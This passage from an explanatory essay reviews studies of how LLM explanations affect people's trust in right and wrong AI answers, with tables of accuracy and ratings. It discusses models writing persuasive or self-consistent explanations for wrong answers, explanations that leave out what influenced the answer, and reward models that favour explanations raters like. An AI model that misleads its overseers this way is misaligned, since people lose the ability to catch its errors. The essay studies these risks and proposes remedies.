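| Wrong after reading it | 44.10% | 40.20% |

The test had about 460 questions, so the trained model's explanations corrected about nine more answers and left people wrong on about 18 fewer. Differences this small could be due to chance. The model's own accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.1%, but this was still higher than the 59.8% accuracy of people who had read its explanations.

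An explanation can also be useful by this measure even if it is false. One question asked whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a movement of the 1920s. The explanation wrongly dated the movement to the late 1600s and Capone's birth to 1888. It still counted as useful because it led people to the correct answer, which was yes.

The measure also doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model is usually right, explanations that persuade people to agree with it will seem useful, even if they make its mistakes harder to catch.

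### Trust in right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested right and wrong answers separately. They asked 308 people eight difficult factual questions and showed them an AI's answer to each. Half the AI's answers were wrong, and each came alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both. The table shows how often people then answered correctly:

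| Shown with the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, though these sources were real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the links in AI answers.

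Showing people an explanation as well as the sources raised their accuracy by 6.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, the explanation would help overall once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. A developer might reasonably keep the explanations in that case, even though the explanations would make the remaining errors harder to catch.

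People's ratings would be a poor guide to usefulness. When they saw an explanation without sources, they rated the justification 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. They rated sources without an explanation lower, at 4.45 for right answers and 3.90 for wrong ones, although sources were better at helping them reject wrong answers. A reward model trained on these ratings would give higher scores to explanations than to sources.

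Sources might have helped more if more people had opened them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. But people who check sources may also be more careful in other ways.

Some explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People answered correctly 30.3% of the time when a wrong answer came with an inconsistent explanation, and 16.7% when the explanation was consistent. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were inconsistent, so the difference may partly reflect those questions. But training that makes explanations more consistent without correcting the answers could remove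 a useful sign that an answer is wrong, as may have happened when Wen and colleagues' model learned to write more consistent arguments.

### Later studies of trust

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared different types of explanation by asking five groups of 25 people to judge a model's answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for them to check. The last column is calculated from the published results.

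| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76.0% | 55% |
| Summary of its reasoning | 64.6% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against the answer made people better at telling right from wrong answers. That conclusion is too strong, because people who saw the full reasoning were as accurate overall as those who saw the arguments, at 60.4%. Each group also judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of five or six points could easily be chance. Jain and colleagues had found that opposing arguments reduced overreliance but didn't help raters even when the AI's verdict was right.

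Explanations don't always increase trust in wrong answers. In a fact-checking study reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations did not make people rely more on wrong answers. People often used evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) suggests that explanations could offer evidence without recommending a decision. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that search results were a safer aid to raters than a verdict.

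### What human judgement can train

Ratings of explanations can directly teach a model only to write explanations that people like. Human judgement can also teach it to write useful ones, but people need to judge the answer instead of rating the explanation. A developer could show them explanations for a mix of answers already known to be right or wrong, and reward an explanation when it leads a reader to the correct verdict. The story about the fishermen would then lose points whenever it led someone to accept 1887. FeedbackQA's explanation test was similar, but it relied on earlier workers' ratings instead of established answers.

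Judging whether an explanation is faithful requires evidence about what produced the answer. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, nine of 16 people thought ChatGPT's explanations gave at least a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answers, but they had no way to check. A developer can examine the model's internal computations or remove a possible influence, such as the leaflet. Removing it shows whether it affected the answer, but not how the model used it. A developer can also make the answer depend on the explanation, as TeachMe does by choosing the answer with the highest-scoring premises.

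People can judge faithfulness if they have this evidence. If a rater knows that the chatbot stops answering "1887" when the leaflet is removed, they can give a lower score to an explanation that leaves the leaflet out and a higher score to one that mentions it. Those scores would reward the model for disclosing what influenced its answer, which the disclaimers in *Truthful or Fabricated?* did not do.
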